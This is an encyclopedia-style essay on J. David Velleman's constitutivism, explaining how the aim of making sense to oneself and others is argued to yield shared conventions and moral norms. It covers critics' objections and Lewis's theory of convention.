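# Deriving social norms from the aim of mutual intelligibility

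## The idea that action aims at making sense

Constitutivism, as Katsafanas (2018) describes it in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, is the view in moral philosophy that agents become committed to certain normative claims just by acting. One of its main defenders, the American philosopher J. David Velleman (born 1952), holds that whatever else people are trying to do when they act, they are also trying to do something that makes sense to them. In *How We Get Along* (2009) and *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), Velleman extends this claim from single agents to groups. He argues that people who have to understand one another settle on shared ways of thinking, feeling and acting, which give them reasons they cannot dismiss and tend to look like a morality. The starting point includes nothing about fairness, harm or the interests of other people, which makes the derivation interesting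 but also hard to believe at first.

### Belief, chess and the constitutive aim

Much of what people do is not action in the full sense. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, describes a child who accidentally brushes a glass off a table. You catch it by reflex, before you fully realise it is falling. Later an older child picks up a glass, smirks and tells you to catch it, and you do. The movement and the goal, keeping the glass from smashing, are the same both times, but only the second catch is fully your action. Since both catches have a goal, Velleman proposes that the reflex lacks a further aim, one that every action shares whatever its other goals. This would be a constitutive aim, meaning an aim that behaviour must have to count as action at all.

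Velleman models the aim of action on the aim of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces the slogan that belief aims at truth to the British philosopher Bernard Williams in 1973. Velleman gives the slogan a definite sense by comparing belief with assuming and imagining, which also involve treating something as true but have different purposes. You assume something to explore a possibility, imagine it to stir or satisfy a desire, and believe it in an attempt to get the truth right. Someone who treats a proposition as true with no sensitivity to whether it is true has no belief about it, not even a careless one. The aim need not be conscious, and can lie in the way mental mechanisms form and revise beliefs. Singh's *What's in an Aim?* classes this as the teleological reading of constitutive aims, on which such an aim is literally a goal or end.

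The comparison matters for what it implies about reasons. Wet pavements give anybody who notices them a reason to believe that it has rained, whatever that person's tastes or ambitions. The reason is general even though it influences only creatures inclined toward the truth, because a creature without that inclination does not form beliefs.

Chess has the same structure. A player's reason to sacrifice a pawn depends on the aim of winning. But a pawn can be sacrificed only within a game, and anyone in a position to do it already has that aim. The reason therefore holds for bold and cautious players alike. Even a player who secretly wants to lose, perhaps to spare a child's feelings, has to keep playing toward a win, however feebly, in order to lose. Someone who pushes the pieces about aimlessly has stopped playing, and reasons for sacrificing a pawn no longer apply to them.

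Velleman applies all this to action. A reason for acting would be a consideration that bears on the aim every action shares. A creature without that aim would not be acting, so reasons for acting would not apply to it, and it would not be making a mistake by lacking the aim.

In the 1996 paper, Velleman tentatively calls the aim of action autonomy, meaning conscious control of one's own behaviour. On his unusual account of this control, when you catch the thrown glass, you first accept that you are going to put out your hand, and you put it out partly because you have accepted this. Your knowledge of what you are doing precedes the movement and helps to produce it. With the reflex, you learn of the movement only afterwards, by observation. *How We Get Along* calls the aim self-understanding, which requires being able to explain what one is doing as well as knowing it.

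### The good cry

That book begins with an example in which you are crying uncontrollably, then get hold of yourself and settle down to have a good cry. Velleman (2014) explains the difference in *Responses to Critics*. The uncontrolled crying simply manifests grief. When you have a good cry, you also know what you are crying about, you see crying as the thing that it makes sense to do, and you carry on partly because of that. If you had been unable to think of anything to cry about, you would have wondered why you were crying, and the tears would have tapered off.

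Grief is still the main motive for crying, and nobody cries in order to understand themselves. Velleman calls the drive toward self-understanding a second-order motive, one that concerns how an agent acts on other motives and can only reinforce or oppose them. The philosopher Phil Clark, in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (2014), quotes a comparison with efficiency from *How We Get Along*. You can pursue efficiency only by trying to do something else efficiently, and you still want that other thing for its own sake. Similarly, if you close a door against a cold draught, you do it because you want to be warm, and the aim of making sense bears on whether and how you close it.

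Aiming to make sense means doing something only if it makes sense. It doesn't require seeking out intelligible things to do, just as a sensible believer doesn't set out to accumulate truths. When someone has some motive for each of several actions, the aim favours the one that makes the most sense.

For Velleman, conduct makes sense, or is intelligible, when one can explain it in everyday psychological terms as the effect of the particular agent's motives, beliefs, habits and character. Calling conduct intelligible doesn't imply that it is wise or appropriate, as "it makes sense" often does in ordinary English. A snub from someone who bears grudges is perfectly intelligible, and a theft may be too. Velleman needs this sense because he hopes to explain what is appropriate or right in terms of what is intelligible, and the explanation would be circular if intelligibility already included rightness.

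He credits this one drive with several features that set action apart from mere behaviour. Agents know what they are doing when they act, choose between alternatives, commit themselves to future actions, and act for reasons. Unlike the uncontrolled sobbing, which had none of these features, the good cry had them, since it was up to you whether to have it and you had it for a reason.

To show how the drive might operate from one moment to the next, Velleman compares the agent to an actor. A "method" actor really feels the character's emotion and channels it into behaviour that fits the character. An improvising method actor does the same without a script, and has to stay in character or the scene will stop making sense. Velleman then supposes that the actor plays himself, in his actual circumstances and with the emotions he actually has. In *Reflecting*, the fourth chapter of the 2009 book,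 he adds that the actor is his own first audience. This actor is an ordinary agent, who both produces the behaviour and wants to understand it, and who can make it easier to understand by doing what he is already prepared to understand.

The self-improviser must really be the character he plays and have the feelings and motives he displays, or the understanding he arrives at will be false. So the theory does not imply that everyone is pretending. Velleman grants that the likeness to stage improvisation is imperfect. He notes in the chapter *Meaning* that a stage improviser is also trying to further the arc of the drama, and a theatre audience has interests that people do not have in their own behaviour.

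### Between Kant and Williams

Many reasons depend on what a person wants. If you no longer want to run a marathon, you lose your reason to train for it. If moral demands were like that, a person could escape them by not caring. But if a norm followed from the nature of action itself, not caring would be no escape, because a person would have to stop being an agent to give up the aim behind it. The norm would apply even to someone who dislikes it or has never thought about it. Constitutivists hope to establish norms of this kind, though critics such as David Enoch and Kieran Setiya deny that Velleman has found an aim that binds agents in this way.

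An older dispute about whether morality is objective lies behind this idea. John Mackie, an Australian philosopher, held that moral demands could be objective only if they were part of the fabric of the world. In a passage that Velleman quotes at the start of *Foundations*, the book's fifth chapter, Williams describes a different view, which he finds in Immanuel Kant. On this view, a demand can also be objective if one must accept it to be a rational agent. Like the demands of logic, it need not be part of the fabric of the world. Kant thought that the fundamental demands of morality meet this condition, and that acting immorally is therefore irrational.

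Williams accepted Kant's idea of objectivity but thought Kant was wrong to suppose that morality has it. He held that something can be a reason for a person only if it engages a motive that the person has or could come to have by sound deliberation. People's motives differ, and someone whose motives give them no reason to be moral may be unpleasant or dangerous without reasoning badly. For Williams, morality is in that sense rationally optional.

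Velleman accepts Williams's premise about motives but rejects his conclusion. If every agent must have a certain motive, then reasons that rest on it alone need not vary from one agent to another. Velleman calls this the Kantian strategy, though he replaces Kant's universalisability, the requirement that everybody could act on one's principle, with intelligibility. The strategy achieves less than it may seem to because, as Clark observes, all agents might share the motive of self-understanding while what makes sense for each of them still depended on desires they just happen to have. Stealing could therefore still make sense for a thief, given his desires.

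Velleman therefore holds that rationality supports morality indirectly, or "at one remove", as he writes in the introduction to *How We Get Along*. Practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, supports certain ways of living together, and morality grows out of those, with a less secure basis than rationalists usually claim for it. According to the first chapter, *Acting*, rational agency induces moral patterns in a way of life through a gradual and contingent process of reasoning together, but it does not mandate those patterns, still less the individual actions that make them up. Velleman describes this as "pro-moral", meaning that practical reasoning favors morality but leaves a rational person able to act immorally.

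Hazlett (2009), in a review of the book, highlights Velleman's description of the result as a middle ground between Williams and Kant. The rational support for morality does not depend on anyone happening to feel sympathy for others, as it would for Williams, but it also falls short of the guarantee Kant wanted.

### From one agent to a group

In his third chapter, *Interacting*, Velleman asks what follows from recognising another person as a rational agent. He answers that one should regard that person as a fellow self-improviser, and this changes what it makes sense to do. A customer who haggles is doing something intelligible only if the seller can take it as haggling. In the chapter *Theory*, Velleman says more generally that to have an understandable way of replying to people, you may need to understand their replies to you, which may require that you have already made yourself understood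 to them. Like a troupe of improvising actors, the members of a community need shared scenarios that they can vary.

The argument about groups uses the idea of a coordination problem, a situation in which each party does best by matching the others and more than one match is possible. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether they both keep left or both keep right.

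A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, though another regularity would have worked too. Driving on the left is a convention in Britain. The notion comes from David Lewis, Velleman's doctoral supervisor, who formalized it in 1969.

Mores are the ways of thinking, feeling and acting on which a community has converged. A community here is a group of people who live near one another and so often have to deal with one another. Mores include what people admire, laugh at or resent, as well as small matters like which fork to use or how high a hemline should be, and a person can be justified in ignoring them. A morality, by contrast, makes what Velleman calls "inexorable demands on unavoidable matters", and he has to explain how mores could ever do that.

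The first of the argument's five steps is a claim about what action is. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman describes his account of how mores arise as "speculative sociology", and it draws on claims about how human beings live together.

1. **Agents aim to make sense to themselves.** Whatever else they want, they are guided in pursuing it by a drive toward self-understanding, and without that guidance their behaviour would not be action.

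2. **This aim, or a need for company, requires that others understand them.** Velleman offers both grounds. In the 2009 book, agents find it easier to make sense of themselves within a life that others share and understand. In the later book he begins from a drive toward sociality, the human need to deal with others as persons and to have them do likewise.

3. **Groups therefore converge on shared ways of acting.** People have to interpret one another on the fly, and they do it by assuming that others mostly believe and want what they do themselves. Each then has a motive to fit the assumption that others will make. The outcome is mutual interpretability, a condition in which members can readily understand one another.

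4. **The shared ways give members binding reasons.** What counts as a reason for what depends on a community's mores, rather as "straight ahead" depends on which way one is facing. The direction is no less real for that, and someone facing that way can follow it without first stating where they stand.

5. **The shared ways tend to be recognisably moral.** Human nature limits what people can converge on, and coordination that nobody manages tends to favour arrangements from which all parties benefit. Velleman claims a tendency and a family resemblance here, and he allows that a community's version of morality may be an appalling one.

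## Why an agent would need to be understood by others

In the second step of the argument, Velleman moves from people who want to make sense to themselves to people who need others to understand them. It seems possible to want the first without needing the second. Someone making tea alone knows why they are doing it, and nobody else has to know. Velleman argues for the connection from self-understanding in 2009 and from the drive toward sociality in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (first published in 2013). The two arguments differ over who has to be understood.

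### Replying to someone who is replying to you

Velleman's 2009 argument concerns what happens when one agent meets another. Decision theorists, who study rational choice mathematically, would say that each should do whatever best serves their own goals, given what they expect the other to do on the same basis. Kant would say that each should respect the other and never treat them merely as a means. Velleman instead pictures the two as fellow improvisers. To deal with another improviser, you need to understand what they are doing, and you understand it best through their wants, plans, habits and emotions.

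Suppose Ana makes a deadpan joke about Ben's cooking, and Ben takes it seriously and apologises. If Ana thinks he is playing along, she may follow up with something harsher and then be baffled when he leaves the room. She knew what she meant, but she can't find a reply that makes sense until she knows what Ben is doing, which depends on how he took the joke. So she has a motive to make the joke recognisable as a joke, even if she cares only about understanding her own part in the conversation.

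Ana might still prefer to mislead Ben. According to Hazlett, Velleman answers that honest collaboration is a simpler and therefore more reliable way of making sense. A deceiver has to act out a false story while remembering the true one, and has to interpret the other person's replies as replies to the false story. This takes extra work, but a skilled confidence trickster may understand both her own conduct and her victim's replies very well. The argument therefore gives agents a reason to prefer honesty when other things are equal, but it doesn't show that they need to be honest.

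Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, also objects to the comparison with improvising actors. People watching bad acting usually understand what is happening on stage, but they are bored and disappointed because they can't lose themselves in the play. Schapiro takes this to be an aesthetic complaint. If so, the theatre is a poor guide to why anyone would want their own behaviour to be intelligible. Velleman replies that an audience can lose itself in a play only if the characters are believable, which depends on whether their behaviour makes sense. This dispute does little to weaken the argument about groups, since Ana would have the same difficulty with Ben if nobody compared her to an actor.

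### The social Turing test

The argument in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* rests on a drive toward sociality, which living alongside other people is not enough to satisfy. Velleman calls it a drive rather than a desire because its object is too indefinite. One could describe it as a drive to connect with others, to function as a person among other persons, or simply to be a person, insofar as personhood is a social status. Dealing with people as persons requires trying to understand them and to make yourself understood, so the drive toward sociality brings with it a drive toward mutual interpretation.

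Velleman illustrates this with the test for machine intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a computer exchanges typed messages with a human judge and tries to pass as human. In Velleman's view, everybody is in the computer's position whenever they deal with other people. Others may class a person who fails as mentally ill, or as too weird to bother with. Whatever a conversation is about, your standing as somebody worth talking to is also at stake, because the other person can always end it.

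In an earlier chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman presents a model of how people pass. He takes it from Second Life, an online world where users act through animated figures called avatars. He argues that real people resemble these users, with their own bodies as the avatars. They enact their conception of who they are so that others can interpret them.

Passing requires being ordinary, as the sociologist Harvey Sacks put it, at least to a large extent. An odd sense of humour still has to be recognisable as a sense of humour, and Velleman doubts that laughing at manhole covers would qualify. Other people also need to be able to tell when you are serious. Saying that you are serious won't help unless they can tell that you mean it. They can tell more easily if people around you take certain things seriously by default and you do too.

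### Who has to be understood

If self-understanding is the constitutive aim of action, and dealing with others puts that aim at risk, then any agent who has to deal with others has a motive to be understood, even one who dislikes company. The argument from sociality, by contrast, applies only to creatures that have a social drive. In a review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Antti Kauppinen (2015) describes this drive in a footnote as deep-rooted but presumably contingent. He contrasts this with a stronger claim in one of Velleman's manuscripts, that the force of mores comes from the internal aim of action.

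The difference matters because Velleman set out to find reasons that nobody can escape by wanting different things. A hermit who lacked the drive would escape them, and so might an artificial agent. The difference would not matter much if Velleman were writing only about human beings and all of them had the drive.

Velleman does not keep the two arguments apart. In the introduction to the 2015 edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he calls the need to make sense of others and to others, for the sake of interacting with them, "constitutive of agency". This would give the argument from sociality the same reach as the argument from self-understanding. The serious drawback is that a creature with no interest in company would not be an agent at all, however carefully it planned its days. Velleman comes close to accepting this in the book's central chapter, where he writes that there are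 no reasons for acting where the drive toward sociality is absent. Read literally, that would mean a hermit who lacked this drive had no reason to light a fire when cold.

### Charity and generosity

People seldom have long to work out what someone else is doing. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interpreting others at all requires charity, the assumption that they mostly believe what is true and want what is good by the interpreter's own standards, however much time and evidence the interpreter has. Velleman needs only the weaker claim that people in a hurry have to rely on charity. He compares them to programmers with a library of ready-made routines, in which the easiest routines to reach come from the interpreter's own beliefs and desires.

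Since you also need others to interpret you, you need both charity and what Velleman calls generosity, which means making their charitable assumptions about you true.

Shared attitudes reduce the number of ways an observer might read a person. Suppose that a person's behaviour depends on ten attitudes, each of which they either have or lack, and that having one tells you nothing about the others. There are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to read the person. If everyone in the community shares eight of the ten, only 2<sup>2</sup>, or four, readings remain. An observer can try out four readings in the middle of a conversation, but not 1,024. The two unshared attitudes correspond to what Velleman describes as a thin layer of eccentricity on top of a deep fund of shared attitudes.

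Real attitudes are not independent, so the count exaggerates how hard it is to understand a stranger. But it does show why the burden falls on people with unusual attitudes. If you lack one of the eight attitudes that everybody else has, a charitable observer will still choose among the same four readings, all of which will be wrong.

The count also shows that you can be readable without sharing your neighbours' attitudes. If they know that you hold the opposite view on all eight matters, they too have only four readings to consider. They need to know your attitudes, and similarity is just an easy way of knowing them. Velleman can reply that it is usually the only way quick enough, which is plausible for strangers and acquaintances. But old friends know each other's peculiarities and can interpret them just as fast, so we should expect less pressure to be ordinary between friends than at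 a shop counter.

### Whether every action has the aim

Several critics doubt the 2009 argument's starting premise about action. Hazlett describes unwrapping a bagel, feeling hungry and taking a bite. Eating it makes perfect psychological sense, but he was not trying to do something that makes sense. He ate the bagel because he wanted it and knew how to eat it. To say that he also aimed to be intelligible would credit him with "one thought too many".

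Hazlett then allows that this may be irrelevant. For Velleman, actions meet or fail the standard of intelligibility whether or not the agent cares about it, much as a belief can be false whether or not the believer cares. This defence is less useful for the second step than for the first. Ana tries to be understood because something moves her to, and a standard she didn't care about would not move her.

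Velleman does think that people care, though mostly without noticing. His *Responses to Critics* (2014) describes practical reasoning as the conscious tip of an unconscious iceberg, and cites psychological research on how people keep their behaviour consistent with their view of themselves. On this account, people would notice the motive mainly when something went wrong. If Hazlett had found himself unwrapping a bagel with no appetite and no idea why, he would probably have stopped. That is a fair answer to the example, but it covers only self-understanding, since a person can eat a bagel and know why with nobody else there.

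Clark accepts Velleman's account of action for the sake of argument but denies that it yields an aim common to all actions. He compares acting to searching. Anyone who searches for their keys must aim to find their keys, and anyone who searches for your dog must aim to find your dog, but it doesn't follow that everyone who searches has a general aim of finding things. Someone might have that aim, and might look for the world's largest frying pan just to have something to find, but most searchers want the thing they are looking for.

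Clark thinks that action may be like this. He imagines making shrimp Alfredo while sighing without noticing it. The cooking is an action and the sighing is not. On Velleman's account, the cooking is an action because Clark is trying to behave in a way he can understand. But this aim covers only what he does about the shrimp Alfredo, such as whether to make it and whether to use the oven, and not his sighing. An agent who has never heard of shrimp Alfredo will have other aims, each tied to some other activity. If acting requires only aims like these, agents need not share any single motive, and Velleman loses the inescapable motive that was supposed to set his view apart from Williams's.

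Velleman answers that Clark has added a restriction to the account. On Velleman's account, an action is an attempt to behave in a way that makes sense, not just one that makes sense as regards shrimp Alfredo. Before Clark decided what to cook, he aimed to do whichever alternative made more sense, and he had no aim specifically about shrimp Alfredo. Such an aim could not have helped him choose the dish, because he would have acquired it only by choosing.

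Velleman also argues that a person wondering whether to look for their keys may not yet aim to find them, but that as soon as a person wonders whether to do something, they aim to do it only if it makes sense. They can satisfy that aim by not doing it.

The point about choice is good, but Clark has a possible answer. To choose between shrimp Alfredo and an omelette, you need an aim that covers both dishes, but not obviously one that also covers tomorrow's choice of shoes. Velleman would say that an agent who reliably acquires such an aim whenever a choice comes up must have a general motive behind it. This is likely as a matter of psychology, but it is less clear whether it follows from the bare idea of acting.

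Clark suggests falling back on the weaker claim that human beings can't help having the general motive. Velleman already distinguishes what is inescapable for agents as such from what is naturally inescapable for humans, who can stop trying to understand themselves only for a while, by daydreaming, getting absorbed in something or going to sleep. If it relied on the weaker claim, the argument from self-understanding would rest on a fact about human psychology, as the argument from sociality does, and neither would show that every possible agent needs to be understood.

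Clea Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, argues that some agents deliberately do things that fit neither their own conception of themselves nor anyone else's. A cautious accountant, for example, might bet a month's wages on a horse because it is the last thing that she or anybody else would expect of her. Her bet seems to be a clear case of action.

One could reply that the bet does make sense, as an attempt to escape a character she finds stifling. But this reply risks making intelligibility too easy to achieve. If every deliberate act makes sense in light of whatever prompted it, the aim of being intelligible rules out very little and gives people hardly any reason to be ordinary.

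A better reply uses Velleman's claim that the drive toward self-understanding works alongside other motives and can lose to them. The accountant may have this drive and bet anyway, just as a chess player may make a weak move while still playing to win. Velleman also allows, as Hazlett notes, that trying out a new way of living may begin with pretence. Rees would then have to show that the accountant lacks the drive altogether, and choosing the less intelligible option does not show this. However, the reply concedes that people can knowingly make themselves harder to understand and still be fully agents.

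### Secrecy, lying and solitude

Velleman insists that the need to be understood has exceptions. You can take bottle caps seriously, for example, because you can collect them at home or with other collectors, where nobody has to interpret your hobby immediately. You can also be secretive, deceptive or inscrutable at times, but he says in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that such occasions must be rare, or you will fail the social Turing test.

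This seems right about inscrutable people but doubtful about liars. Other people can easily interpret a successful liar, though they get him wrong. A machine passes Turing's test by imitation, so the test is an awkward model for a need to be honest. Velleman even says that people should preferably fit their behaviour to the attitudes others can most readily attribute to them, and adds in a note that they may not actually have those attitudes.

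He could answer that being taken for someone else does not satisfy a drive toward connection, so a person who lied to everybody would be lonely even if nobody found out. That is probably true of many people, but the answer depends on a more specific drive to be known accurately as well as accepted. Without that drive, the case against lying has to come from the 2009 argument, where the liar's problem is the effort of keeping track of two stories.

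Secrecy raises a different problem. Velleman says that a person's motives may be so strong that being open with others would make him unintelligible to himself, and he calls the person alone a "minimal community". As Kauppinen puts it, someone who couldn't make sense of doing what everyone expects may have stronger reason to do something that puzzles others. Self-understanding can therefore outweigh being understood by others, which suggests that it is more basic, as in the 2009 book. This also restores the hermit's reason to light the fire. But if one person can be a community, it is harder to see why anyone needs a larger one.

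In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) argues that people seem able to achieve self-intelligibility alone. Someone who can shave, start a car and make tea without help already seems to be an agent. Walden accepts that shared ways of acting help people understand themselves, but objects that how strongly this pushes people, and in what direction, depends on how human psychology and culture happened to develop. A small, closed circle might even serve self-understanding better than a wide one.

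*The Politics of the Self* describes imaginary creatures called Anchorites, named after a kind of religious recluse, for whom the question of how to get along with others never arises. Shared norms matter to human beings because that question does arise for them. The essay also describes Super-Anchorites, for whom even stability in their own desires over time is not an important good.

Walden connects agency with other people in another way. To act, you need beliefs and intentions that are about particular things. Suppose Nigel wants to blow up Windsor Castle, but a bad guidebook has confused it with Buckingham Palace, and all his preparations concern the palace. Walden argues that facts others could in principle observe must settle what his plan is about, since his own conviction that he is plotting against Windsor does not. Walden adds that these facts settle it only as part of an interpretation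 of Nigel, so every agent must be interpretable by somebody who knows everything that observation could reveal.

If that is correct, the requirement covers hermits and liars as well, since an observer with complete information could interpret them too. But it constrains their behaviour much less, because someone with unlimited time and evidence could interpret Nigel even if he were neither ordinary nor honest. Davidson would add that this observer must still find most of Nigel's beliefs true, which rules out little beyond the wildest eccentricity. Walden recognises that being interpretable does not itself require any particular attitude to one's interpreters, so he also argues that agents who reflect on their reasons must recognise other people's authority to interpret them, much as a baseball player recognises the umpire's.

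Velleman's explanation of shared ways of acting depends on interpreters who are short of time, and exceptions give them many more readings to check. In the example with ten attitudes, an observer who assumed that you shared all eight of the common ones had four readings to consider. If the observer has to allow that you might depart from any one of the eight, there are 36. Allowing for up to two departures gives 148, and up to three gives 372, more than a third of the original total.

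These numbers support Velleman's view that exceptions must be rare, but only for attitudes that others have to take into account on the spot. A customer's private oddities, even dozens of them, make no extra work for a shopkeeper if they never come up at the counter. But someone who meant something unusual by greetings, thanks and apologies would be exhausting to deal with, even if they were ordinary in every other way.

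## How a group settles on shared kinds of action

A greeting works only if the other person can tell that it is one. In the third step of the argument, Velleman says much the same about most of what people do around others. Because people need their neighbours to understand them, a group gradually settles, without anyone having to plan it, on kinds of action that all its members recognise and on usual ways of performing them.

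### Being ordinary

Harvey Sacks, who studied everyday conversation, thought that whatever people are doing, they are also being ordinary. On a dull evening, few would pass the time by examining the wall. They turn on the television, partly because they know that this is how anybody has a usual evening. Sacks found the same pattern in affairs, drug-taking and crime. Velleman writes in the chapter *Doables* that someone who robs an all-night grocery instead of watching television will still rob it in the ordinary way, having seen it done on television.

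What is ordinary depends on what most people do, and most people are trying to do what is ordinary. Nothing is ordinary until they converge on something, which is why Velleman calls ordinariness a coordination problem. In *How We Get Along*, he accepts this circularity. People converge on certain ways of acting, and others understand these as the ways people act in order to make themselves understood.

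In the chapter *Morality Here and There*, Velleman argues that shared ways of acting are local for the same reason languages are. People speak so that whoever they meet will understand them, and for most of history they mainly met their neighbours. Each region therefore settled on a language, and regions that had no contact had no reason to settle on the same one.

### What people can set out to do

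To act intentionally, you need some idea of what you are going to do, which you then carry out. You can occasionally invent a new thing to do, but mostly you use ideas you learned from other people. Velleman calls the kinds of action that a community makes available in this way its doables. He thinks there is no complete list of possible human actions from which each community selects a few to treat as ordinary.

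Kauppinen illustrates this with an arrest. Where he lives, someone making an arrest has to say certain words, take hold of the suspect in a certain way and bring them to the police station. If an officer departs too far from how people ordinarily make arrests there, nobody will recognise it as an arrest and the attempt will fail. The same is true of social visits. Among the Western Apache, hosts and guests may sit together in silence for the first half-hour of a visit. A guest who tried this in most English-speaking towns would fail to pay a sociable visit, however sociable they felt, because the hosts would wonder what was wrong.

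Kauppinen objects to a stronger claim he finds in one of Velleman's manuscripts, that agents aim to perform a kind of action well and that doing it well means coming close to the community's standard example. The ordinary way of arresting Black people may be brutal, but Kauppinen doesn't think that makes a brutal arrest a good one. He suggests that doing something well means serving the purpose of the activity.

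He seems right about this, but the third step doesn't need the stronger claim. An officer who says the right words and brings the suspect to the station has made a recognisable arrest, even if she was unusually gentle. The need to be understood gives her a reason to keep the features by which people identify an arrest, but not everything that usually comes with them. These features can be hard to separate from the rest in practice. For example, a suspect who had only seen rough arrests might mistake a polite one for an invitation.

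Velleman's evidence that doables differ between communities comes mostly from linguistics and anthropology, and some of it is weak. For example, some languages have a single verb that covers eating, drinking, smoking and kissing, but that doesn't show that their speakers can't set out to do just one of these. English has no verb for taking something in through the lips, but English speakers can still decide to do it.

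Promising is a better example. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, who lived with the Ilongot people of the Philippines, was outraged when friends arranged to meet her and didn't appear. They offered no excuses or regrets, and talked instead about gifts that might calm her down. According to Rosaldo, the nearest thing the Ilongot had to a promise was an oath naming some calamity that would befall the speaker if he failed to follow through. Such an oath gives people reason to rely on the speaker, but it doesn't create an obligation to them. An Ilongot who wanted to make a promise in the English sense would have needed listeners who understood that it created such an obligation.

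Different communities probably also share many doables. Hagop Sarkissian points out in a review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that they might arrive at the same ones independently. This matters for whether communities can disagree about morality, but it doesn't undermine the third step, which requires only that people who deal with one another share their kinds of action.

### Scenarios

Many doables make sense only as part of a longer sequence in which several people have roles. Velleman calls these sequences scenarios. His main example, a visit to a restaurant, comes from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who argued that a robot would have to know many such scenarios to simulate an intelligent agent. The customer waits for a table or chooses one, reads the menu, and tells the server what they want, but leaves dessert until later and never orders the salt. Someone who knew only that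 restaurants were places to eat would have trouble getting a meal. They could ask at the door, but only if they knew how people ask for directions.

A customer starts the restaurant scenario because they expect the staff to follow it, and the staff follow it because they expect the customer to do the same. A customer who has walked into a private dinner party by mistake will realize it as soon as the host offers to shake hands.

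Even people with opposed interests may need a common scenario. A mugger has to let his victim know that this is a mugging, or the victim won't know to hand over the wallet. When a nervous mugger shouts "No false moves!", Velleman interprets this as telling the victim to stick to the scenario.

Strangers on a pavement are also doing something together. Each intends to leave the others alone, provided they intend the same. They show this by not staring, not standing too close and not following anyone for long. Velleman says these pedestrians jointly intend to walk apart. To do so, they must agree, without discussing it, on the difference between glancing and staring, and each must be able to count on the others to know it.

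### Converging on feelings

A group also converges on feelings. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman points out that other people need to be able to tell whether you are angry without asking. This is easier if everybody knows which kinds of treatment usually give offence. Suppose people in your town take offence when a guest refuses food. If a guest refuses yours and you go quiet, the others at the table will know why. It also helps if people generally let some slights pass, since otherwise any silence might be an angry one. You will be easiest to read if you are offended by what offends your neighbours and by little else. A group also needs some subjects that people take seriously by default and others that they normally joke about.

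Admiration affects much else that people do, since they tend to imitate those they admire, defer to them and approve of what they say. If a community admired people whose opinions it rejected and whose interests it disdained, its members would constantly act in ways that fitted badly with their other attitudes. Velleman concludes that groups tend to admire the people it makes sense to admire, given everything else the group feels. A group therefore has to settle its feelings in relation to one another.

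Feelings differ from most examples of coordination in that people don't choose them. Someone can't decide to be offended the way a driver can decide to keep left. Velleman offers a partial answer in *Responses to Critics*, citing research showing that people come to want things that experimenters have induced them to choose, and to believe things that experimenters have induced them to say. If acting out a feeling tends to produce it, people who converge on behaviour may come to share feelings too.

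Converging on the behaviour may also be enough. Velleman describes the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, among whom a man who has suffered a loss may stamp up and down the yard of the longhouse, shouting the details of his injury so that others will back his claim to compensation. In Velleman's interpretation, the man does this because he has suffered a loss and this is how an injured party behaves, not because of an inner feeling. His neighbours can understand him without knowing what he feels.

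Velleman says that people may agree to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever they think or feel. When everyone in a courtroom stands as the judge enters, nobody infers that they all respect the judge. This suggests that the need to be understood puts less pressure on what people feel than on how and when they show it.

### Lewis's definition of convention

Shared ways of acting can last without anybody enforcing them. The best-known explanation of how comes from Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026) it is arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis imagines a population whose members keep facing the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if the following conditions hold:

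1. Almost everyone conforms to it.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, given that almost everyone does.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with the first, about which they would have had the same preference if almost everyone had conformed to that one instead.
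6. Conditions 1 to 5 are common knowledge, so everybody knows them, knows that everybody knows them, and so on.

The first two conditions exclude customs that people remember but seldom follow. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, give the example of handing out cigars when a baby is born. Few new parents still do this and nobody expects it, but a parent who did it would be understood at once. Handing out cigars is therefore a doable but not a convention, so a community can have many more doables than its members regularly perform.

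The third condition restricts conventions to cases where people's interests mostly coincide. The mugger and his victim share a scenario, but they rank the outcomes very differently. The fourth condition separates conventions from habits. A family may always sit in the same places at dinner, but if nobody would mind a change, the seating is not a convention in Lewis's sense. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on convention notes, everybody eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions because people have no alternative to them.

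The sixth condition causes trouble when one applies the definition to doables. Lepore and Stone describe an objection by the philosopher Tyler Burge, who imagined an isolated population that believes its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know they could have spoken differently, so by Lewis's definition their language is not a convention. Many people similarly don't know that their own customs could have been different. Emanuel Schegloff, who worked with Sacks, observed that to members of a culture its actions just *are* invitations, promises or insults.

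Velleman's argument does require some common knowledge. The pedestrians must know that the others know what staring is, but they don't have to know that another community might draw the line between glancing and staring somewhere else. Velleman can therefore drop that requirement from Lewis's definition and keep the idea that each person conforms because the others do. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki also thinks Lewis expects people to reason too much about one another's thoughts.

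A convention can begin without any agreement. Lepore and Stone explain that when people first face a coordination problem, they do whatever occurs to them, and because people are alike in many ways, their actions sometimes match by luck. A success gives them a precedent to follow next time, and after enough successes they confidently expect one another to follow it. A convention can also be a small scenario in which people have different roles. When Lewis was growing up in Oberlin, Ohio, if a telephone call was cut off, the caller rang back and the other person waited.

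### Two greetings

A simple game shows how a convention can persist even when everybody would prefer another one. People meet at random and greet each other at the same moment, using one of two greetings, A or B. A is the better greeting, perhaps because it is warmer, but matching on either is better than a mismatch.

| | The other person uses A | The other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You use A** | 3 each | 0 each |
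| **You use B** | 0 each | 2 each |

Let *p* be the share of people who use A. Someone who uses A meets another A-user with probability *p*, so they can expect 3*p* from each encounter. Someone who uses B can expect 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 3*p* = 2 − 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4. If more than 40% of people use A, it has the higher expected value, so B-users have a reason to switch to it. If fewer than 40% do, A-users have a reason to switch to B.

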